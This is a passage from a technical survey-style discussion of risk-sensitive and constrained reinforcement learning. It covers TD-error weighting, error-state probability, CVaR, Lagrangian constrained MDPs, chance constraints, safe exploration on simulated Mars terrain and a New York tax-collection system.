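Neuneier and Mihatsch (1998), in *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, leave the return alone and change how the agent learns from surprises. If δ is the temporal-difference error of a move, the update becomes

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(1 - \kappa\,\mathrm{sign}(\delta)\bigr)\,\delta$$

with κ between −1 and 1. A positive κ shrinks the effect of good surprises and enlarges that of bad ones. At κ = 0.5, a fall counts three times as much as a success of the same size.

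The value the delivery robot learns for crossing the ledge settles where the weighted errors average to zero. This value is 94 at κ = 0 and about 82 at κ = 0.5. The lower value makes turning onto the ledge worth 74, less than the corridor's 81. The robot switches to the corridor at a κ of about 0.25. *Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning* (Shen and colleagues, 2014) points out that, in this kind of method, transforming the errors in effect transforms the transition probabilities too. At κ = 0.5, the robot values the crossing as if it slipped 2.9% of the time instead of 1%.

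The method avoids both obstacles to using exponential utility, because it learns from single moves and its policy doesn't change over time. Neuneier and Mihatsch prove that the table converges for any κ strictly between −1 and 1. The resulting policy approaches the risk-neutral optimum as κ goes to 0 and the worst-case optimum as κ goes to 1, though learning slows as κ nears −1 or 1.

They tested it on an artificial stock whose price tended to rise but became more likely to crash the higher it went. With κ = 0.9, the agent bought the stock in only five situations, and the worst-case policy never bought it. They then simulated 10,000 runs from a state where a crash was likely. Agents with κ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4 had fewer losses than the agent with κ = 0, while the distribution of their gains hardly changed. A variance penalty discourages variation in gains as well as losses.

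García and Fernández describe the method as a weighted sum of return and risk, with the temporal-difference errors serving as the risk. This is only loosely true. At each step the agent subtracts κ times the average *size* of its errors, measured from the value that already includes the subtraction. Subtracting the plain average would change nothing under ordinary Q-learning, where the errors average zero once the table has settled. At κ = 0.5 the average size of the errors on the ledge is about 23, and subtracting half of that from 94 gives the 82. Over many steps these deductions affect one another, and no simple formula relates the final value to the mean and risk of the whole return.

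### Does variability measure danger?

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, argue that danger may have nothing to do with the return. In a chemical plant, the return is the yield, and it seems inappropriate to express an explosion that kills people in the same units. They define the risk of a policy π in state $s$ as the probability of ever reaching the set of error states Φ:

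$$\rho^\pi(s) = P\bigl(s_i \in \Phi \text{ for some } i \mid s_0 = s\bigr)$$

The survey writes risk as a discounted sum. With γ = 0.9, a policy certain to crash after ten moves would then have a risk of only 0.35. Geibel and Wysotzki also offer a discounted version, because it guarantees that learning converges when the rewards are discounted too, but they warn that it underestimates the risk.

Their aim is to maximize the expected return while keeping the risk below a limit ω. That is a constrained problem, although García and Fernández file it under weighted sums because of how the algorithm works:

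1. The agent learns two tables, one for the expected return $V$ and one for the risk ρ.
2. It acts to maximize $\xi V - \rho$, starting with ξ = 0, so that it first learns the policy with the lowest risk.
3. It raises ξ step by step, giving the return more weight, until the risk exceeds ω.

If the return $V$ and the risk $\rho$ have the same discount factor, maximizing $\xi V - \rho$ is equivalent to maximizing return with a penalty of $1/\xi$ for entering an error state. The designer sets a tolerable probability of entering an error state, and the algorithm searches for the penalty.

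Geibel and Wysotzki first tried this in a 6-by-6 grid. Error squares fill the left and bottom edges. One goal is next to them and the other is in the far corner. Reaching a goal earns 1, and everything else earns 0, including entering an error square, which just ends the trip. The agent moves in an unintended direction with probability 0.21. With γ = 0.9, the minimum-risk policy had an average value of 0.442. The maximum-value policy averaged 0.46 but exceeded the risk limit of 0.13 in two squares. The algorithm stopped at a policy between these two, which kept the risk within the limit in every square outside the error states and had an average value at most about 4% below the maximum.

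In this grid, the variability of a policy's returns does not indicate its risk of ending in an error. Every policy has the same worst case, and a policy that heads for the error squares as fast as possible has no higher variance than one that heads for the goals. A policy that ended in an error every time would always return 0 and so have no variance.

The other test was a tank that feeds a distillation column. At each of 16 steps, the controller sets the outflow, which should stay near 0.8, while random inflows change the tank's level. It is an error for the level to leave its permitted range, but the reward depends only on how far the outflow is from 0.8. When Geibel and Wysotzki ran Neuneier and Mihatsch's algorithm with κ from −1 to 1, it found the same policy each time, an outflow of 0.8 at every step regardless of the level. That policy always earns the best possible return, so there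 are no worse-than-expected results for κ to magnify.

Geibel and Wysotzki's own algorithm did respond to the limit. With a 10% chance of violation allowed, its squared deviation from the ideal outflow averaged 0.02, against 0.048 for an analytical method from 2002. Much of that advantage came from observing the tank's level. When the algorithm had to fix its outflows in advance, as the analytical method did, its average rose to 0.062.

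Both tasks leave the disaster out of the reward, and the result depends on this omission. If an overflow carried a large enough penalty, the tank's return would vary with the danger and κ would matter. The experiments therefore show that variability can fail to reflect a danger the reward leaves out, but not that it fails when the reward penalizes the danger appropriately.

Exponential utility can also handle danger that the task's reward leaves out, if the designer applies it to something other than that reward. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, score each step by the logarithm of the probability of staying in a safe set for one more step. Adding the logarithms and taking the exponential multiplies the probabilities, so the criterion measures the chance of staying safe throughout. The mathematics is the same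 as in Howard and Matheson's criterion, but risk here means the probability of an error.

García and Fernández also object that Mihatsch and Neuneier's method and Geibel and Wysotzki's both lose the true long-term worth of each action by reshaping the values. This is mistaken for Geibel and Wysotzki, whose agent keeps the expected return and the risk in separate tables and combines them only to choose an action, so a user can read either one. The expected return in the table assumes that the agent keeps acting cautiously, so it isn't the most that a risk-neutral agent could earn. Mihatsch and Neuneier's single table does mix return and risk, but a second table, updated with unweighted errors for the same policy, would recover the expected return.

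### Learning the whole distribution

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average return over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. For the ledge, the worst 1% of outcomes average −450, the worst 5% average −18 and the worst 10% average 36. The corridor's CVaR is 81 at every fraction. CVaR always reflects how bad the fall is, while Heger's α-value can leave out the fall entirely. The fraction has no units, so it can stay the same when the designer rescales the rewards, whereas β must change.

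An agent that stores only average returns can't compute CVaR. In 2010, Morimura and colleagues therefore had their agent estimate the whole distribution of returns, from which it could compute various measures of risk. García and Fernández note that the algorithm had proved effective only in a very simple MDP with 14 states.

Larger problems raise the same difficulty as variance. Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020) explain in *Reinforcement Learning* that part of an optimal risk-sensitive policy may not be optimal by itself, so the step-by-step method of dynamic programming no longer works. For example, a gamble may be acceptable for a robot that has already earned a lot of reward but too risky for one that has earned little. Including the reward earned so far in the state usually makes dynamic programming work again, but it also makes the problem larger. They also list methods that optimize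 CVaR by adjusting a policy's parameters directly.

Learning the distribution of returns has since become its own field, distributional reinforcement learning, and applications of risk-averse methods include trading and option hedging. *Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning* (2026) goes back to value tables, and *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives* (2025) optimizes a chosen quantile of the return instead of its mean. But a distribution of returns reflects only what the designer put into the reward. In Geibel and Wysotzki's tank, a constant outflow of 0.8 has the best possible CVaR because its return is 0 in every run, including those in which the tank overflows.

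## What do constraints add, and do they keep learning safe?

In a weighted score, enough extra reward can make up for any amount of risk. A constraint rules out that trade beyond a set limit. The constrained criterion is

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi(R) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h_i(\pi) \le \alpha_i, \quad i = 1, \dots, n$$

where each $h_i$ measures something the designer wants to limit and $\alpha_i$ is the limit. The policies that meet every limit form the set of allowed policies, Γ, and the agent looks for the highest expected return within Γ. In a standard constrained MDP, each $h_i$ is the expected sum of a cost that the agent incurs alongside the reward.

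### Turning a limit into a price

Suppose the delivery robot's designer removes the penalty of 500 for a fall and instead allows an average of at most one fall per 1,000 trips. A fall now ends the trip with a return of 0, so the ledge averages 0.99 × 90 = 89.1, while the corridor still gives 81. Always taking the ledge would break the limit, with an average of ten falls per 1,000 trips. But the robot can take the ledge on a randomly chosen one in ten trips, which meets the limit exactly and raises the average return to 81.81. The best policy in a constrained MDP may therefore have to be random, whereas an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that involves no randomness.

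Lagrangian methods find such policies by charging for the cost. If $F(\pi)$ is the probability of a fall, the agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi(R) - \lambda\,\bigl(F(\pi) - 0.001\bigr)$$

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, acts as a price. With λ fixed, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty for falling, like the penalty in Geibel and Wysotzki's method. Wachi and colleagues give the ease of this conversion as one reason for the popularity of limits on expected cost. After each round of trips, the algorithm adjusts the price:

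$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(F(\pi) - 0.001)\bigr)$$

With a step size η of 10,000 and a starting penalty of 0, the robot first takes the ledge. The fall rate exceeds the limit by 0.009, so the penalty for a fall rises by 90. After nine such rounds the penalty is 810 and the two routes tie, because a 1% chance of losing 810 cancels the ledge's advantage of 8.1. From then on, each round on the ledge raises the penalty by 90 and each round in the corridor lowers it by 10. The robot therefore takes the ledge in about one round out of ten, and the average fall rate settles at the limit.

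The penalty of 810 is the original task's break-even penalty of 900, discounted by one move. If the robot slipped less often, the designer could keep the same limit and let the algorithm find the new penalty.

### Floors and chances

García and Fernández's first kind of constraint is a minimum on the expected return. If the agent is maximizing that same return, the minimum can't change which policy is best. The best policy meets the minimum if any policy does, and if none does, Γ, the set of allowed policies, is empty.

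The floor does matter if it applies to a second reward, or while the agent is still learning. García and Fernández have the learning case in mind, where a designer with a reasonably good policy may want to improve it through exploration without letting the average drop too far. Suppose the robot knows that the corridor is worth 81 and wants to try an unmarked door. With a floor of 80, it can try the door on at most one trip in 81 if the worst possible result is a wasted trip worth 0. If the door might lead to a fall worth −450, it can try only one trip in 531. Both limits depend on the worst possible value, which somebody has to supply before the robot has opened the door.

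A chance constraint lets the agent miss the floor with some small probability ε:

$$P\bigl(\mathbb{E}_\pi(R) \ge \alpha\bigr) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

The formula gives a probability to an expected return, which makes sense when the designer is unsure of the model. If the model were known, the expected return would be a fixed number. Delage and Mannor (2010) studied the uncertain case in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* and found some forms of the problem efficiently solvable and others highly intractable. Xu and Mannor, in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes*, compare the setting to owning many identical machines with the same unknown parameters. The owner wants the average over all the machines to reach a target with high probability and doesn't mind if one machine does badly by chance.

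The risky action from the discussion of robust MDPs averages 9 if its failure probability is 0.05 and 6 if it is 0.2. If the designer gives the lower probability a 90% chance of being right and the higher one 10%, then with a floor of 8 on the average, the action is acceptable at ε = 0.1 but not at ε = 0.05. Even when the action is acceptable, any single attempt may return −10.

Xu and Mannor instead require the return itself to reach a target with a given probability. A traveler with a plane to catch, for example, cares more about the chance of arriving before departure than about the average journey time. In their example, an agent first gains or loses 1 with equal probability, then chooses between a sure 0 and an even chance of gaining 1 or losing 2. Making the same choice regardless of the first result gives a 50% chance of finishing at 0 or above, while gambling only after a loss gives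 a 75% chance. Xu and Mannor prove that the general problem is NP-hard, but when rewards are whole numbers, they solve it by adding the reward earned so far to the state.

### A cap on variance

In their 2012 portfolio study, Tamar and colleagues cap the variance of the return with a penalty method, which subtracts λ times the square of any excess over the cap from the objective. The algorithm improves the policy at one value of λ, then raises λ and continues from that policy, so the solution approaches the cap as λ grows. Variance can't be estimated from a single run, so the algorithm keeps running estimates of the mean and variance and updates them faster than the policy. Tamar and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a local optimum of the penalized objective, which may not be the best policy overall.

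They compared three criteria on the portfolio problem, where the investor divides money between a liquid asset with fixed interest and a non-liquid asset that might default:

- Maximizing the expected return gave a risky policy with the higher gain.
- Capping the variance at 20 gave a less risky policy with a lower gain.
- Maximizing the Sharpe ratio, $\mathbb{E}(R)/\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$, gave a policy that almost never bought the non-liquid asset.

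Tamar and colleagues call the last result interesting and suggest that other risk measures might be more prudent. García and Fernández say it discourages using the ratio. The likely explanation is that the liquid asset pays a positive return with no variance, so the ratio grows without bound as the investor gives up risk. To keep the variance above zero, the experiment forced the policy to choose the non-liquid asset with some minimum probability. In finance, the Sharpe ratio usually subtracts the risk-free return first, which removes this reward for giving up risk. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the usual ratio.

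García and Fernández print the ratio as a product, $\mathbb{E}(R)\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$. When returns are positive, maximizing that product would encourage variance, the opposite of what the experiment found. They probably copied the error from the original paper, which defines the ratio correctly but prints the product in its experiments section.

### Being able to get back

A constraint can also apply to what the agent is still able to do. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, start from ergodicity, the property that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Most exploration algorithms assume it, but it doesn't hold for a helicopter, which can't take off again after a crash. Moldovan and Abbeel call a policy safe if an agent following it, when recalled at a random time, can return home with at least a set probability, called the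 safety level.

They show that a list of safe states wouldn't be enough, because the same move can be part of both a safe policy and an unsafe one. It also isn't enough that a way back exists. Suppose a rover has two equally plausible maps, one with a return path on the left and one with it on the right. A return path certainly exists, but the rover doesn't know which side it is on.

Even deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check:

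1. Average the transition probabilities over everything the agent considers possible.
2. Charge each move for the uncertainty about it. If a move either always works or never works, and the agent gives it a probability $p$ of working, the charge is $2p(1-p)$. This is zero for a known move and 0.5 for a toss-up.
3. Find the best return policy from every state under these charges.
4. Find the policy that explores most while keeping the charged probability of return above the safety level.
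5. Take one step, update the beliefs, and start again.

Step 4 is a constrained MDP, which they solve by linear programming. Its solutions usually involve random choices, and following them sometimes made the agent wander aimlessly. So when the solution allowed several actions, they had the agent take the safest one.

They tested the method on a simulated rover crossing a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily trap itself. The table shows how much the rover reduced uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy.

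| Safety level | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious constrained rover learned more than twice as much. A constraint on the average map without the penalties did as badly as no constraint. However, the safety level does not apply to the whole mission, because the algorithm resets home to the rover's current position at every step. A level of 0.98 therefore doesn't guarantee a 98% chance of returning to the landing site.

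### Legal and resource limits

Abe, Melville and colleagues (2010), in *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, built a system that recommends how New York State should collect unpaid taxes. For each debtor it can recommend a letter, a phone call, a warrant (a lien on the debtor's assets), a levy (which makes a bank or other third party hand over money) or no action. About 300 legal and business rules determine which actions are allowed. For example, the state can't impose a levy without a warrant. Staff time is also limited. In one example, the call center has 225 hours a day and a call takes 0.14 hours, so it can make about 1,600 calls a day.

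Abe and colleagues set the limits at each round of learning, whereas a standard constrained MDP limits the costs added up along a whole trajectory. Their algorithm learns from the histories of many taxpayers at once. It computes the best allocation of actions that the available staff can carry out, where Q-learning would take the maximum over actions. A warrant brings in little by itself, but its estimated value includes the levies it makes possible later.

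The system began operating in December 2009. Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues (2012), in *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State*, report that collections rose by $83 million, or 8.22%, from 2009 to 2010, compared with a usual yearly increase of 2–4%. Revenue per warrant rose by 22% and revenue per levy by 11%, while the state issued 9% fewer warrants and served 3% fewer levies.

These figures come from the tax department and IBM, which built the system together. They compare two years without a control group, and the economy was changing. Still, the department had forecast a rise of only 3%, and it was short of staff for much of 2010. Total revenue from both warrants and levies also went up, whereas dropping the least promising cases would have raised only the revenue per action.

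### The survey's objections

As García and Fernández object, the threshold is hard to choose, and a poor choice makes the constraint too permissive or too restrictive. But the alternatives also need a number, and a tolerable rate of falls is easier to discuss than κ or β. Tamar and colleagues chose variance partly because people find the exponent in exponential utility unintuitive. But a cap on variance is less clear than a cap on falls, because the designer still has to know how much variance is dangerous.

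They also write that many constrained problems are computationally intractable, but the difficulty depends on the constraint. Limits on variance, on the chance of a low return and on the agent's ability to get back to states it has left lead to NP-hard problems. If the limits are on expected costs and the model is known, a linear program solves the problem in polynomial time, as Xu and Mannor note. Large or unknown environments are still hard, but they are hard without constraints too.

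Their last objection is that these methods equate risk with a threshold on the return or its variance, which doesn't suit most risky domains. This is a good objection to those two constraints. In Geibel and Wysotzki's tank problem, the return stays the same when the tank overflows, so no limit on the return or its variance would rule out an overflow. But the objection doesn't apply to Moldovan and Abbeel's limit on getting stuck or to New York's legal rules, both of which the survey places in the same group. It also doesn't apply to a direct limit on the probability of an error state.

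### What later researchers limit

Wachi and colleagues describe constraints as a widely used approach to safe reinforcement learning and sort the common ones into seven formulations. These differ mainly in whether the limit applies to a total or to every step, and whether it must hold on average or with certainty. A speed limit, for instance, should hold at every moment, though it may change along the road.

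The formulations can lead to different behavior. Suppose a robot enters a forbidden zone on one trip in 1,000 and then spends ten steps there. Its probability of entering the zone is 0.001, but its expected number of forbidden steps is 0.01. A limit of 0.005 on the expected number would rule this policy out, while the same limit on the probability would allow it. Researchers often limit the expected number instead of the probability because it is easier to handle. This substitute is cautious because the expected number is never smaller than the probability.

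The best-known algorithms limit the expected total cost. One is constrained policy optimization, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017. In their overview of algorithms, Wachi and colleagues list no theoretical guarantee of optimality or safety for it or for a Lagrangian version of another popular algorithm.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model toward answers that people prefer. A single score can reward a harmful answer for being helpful, so Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues proposed in 2023, maximizes helpfulness under a constraint on average harmfulness. A model that meets this constraint can still produce some harmful answers. No user has to see the harmful text a model writes during training, so the safety of the finished model matters more than safety during learning.

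### Does the agent stay in the safe region?

García and Fernández credit constrained methods with exploring only in the region considered safe, but they also list a drawback: these methods do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term.

Each statement is right about some methods. If the designer knows the limits and can tell in advance which actions would break them, the agent can learn without breaking any. New York's system did this by learning from old records and using rules to remove illegal actions, such as unlawful levies, before the algorithm chose.

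The delivery robot with the adjustable price has no such protection. It is given the limit but has to learn that taking the ledge breaks it. If each round consists of 1,000 trips, the robot falls about 90 times in the nine rounds before the price reaches 810, while the limit allows only nine falls. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) makes the same point about constrained MDPs in general: methods that learn both the dynamics and the safety information promise safety only during deployment.

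García and Fernández list the portfolio algorithm among those that explore only in the safe space, but its penalty method discourages violations without preventing them. Barrier methods keep every intermediate policy within the limit, but Tamar and colleagues left them to future work.

If the limit is an average, the robot can still fall even when the model is fully known. A robot that takes the ledge on one trip in ten meets its limit exactly, but it may fall on its first delivery. To prevent that, the designer needs a limit that holds with certainty at every step, and the robot must then stay in the corridor.

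An agent can respect a limit in unfamiliar territory only if it can judge an action before trying it. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover started with satellite measurements of the terrain and could see some distance ahead. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) uses a statistical model in which nearby places tend to be similarly safe. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, lets the agent enter a new place only when the model predicts with high confidence that the place is safe and that the agent can get back.

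In a simulation covering 120 by 70 meters of the same region of Mars, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area it could reach safely, without entering the crater. Random exploration soon attempted an unsafe action, and a version of SafeMDP that didn't check for a safe way back quickly reached a place with no safe path onward. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* also proves that SafeMDP explores everything it can reach safely and never violates the constraint, if safety varies as regularly as the model assumes. A sudden crevasse in smooth ground could break that assumption, and the rover would not detect it before driving in.
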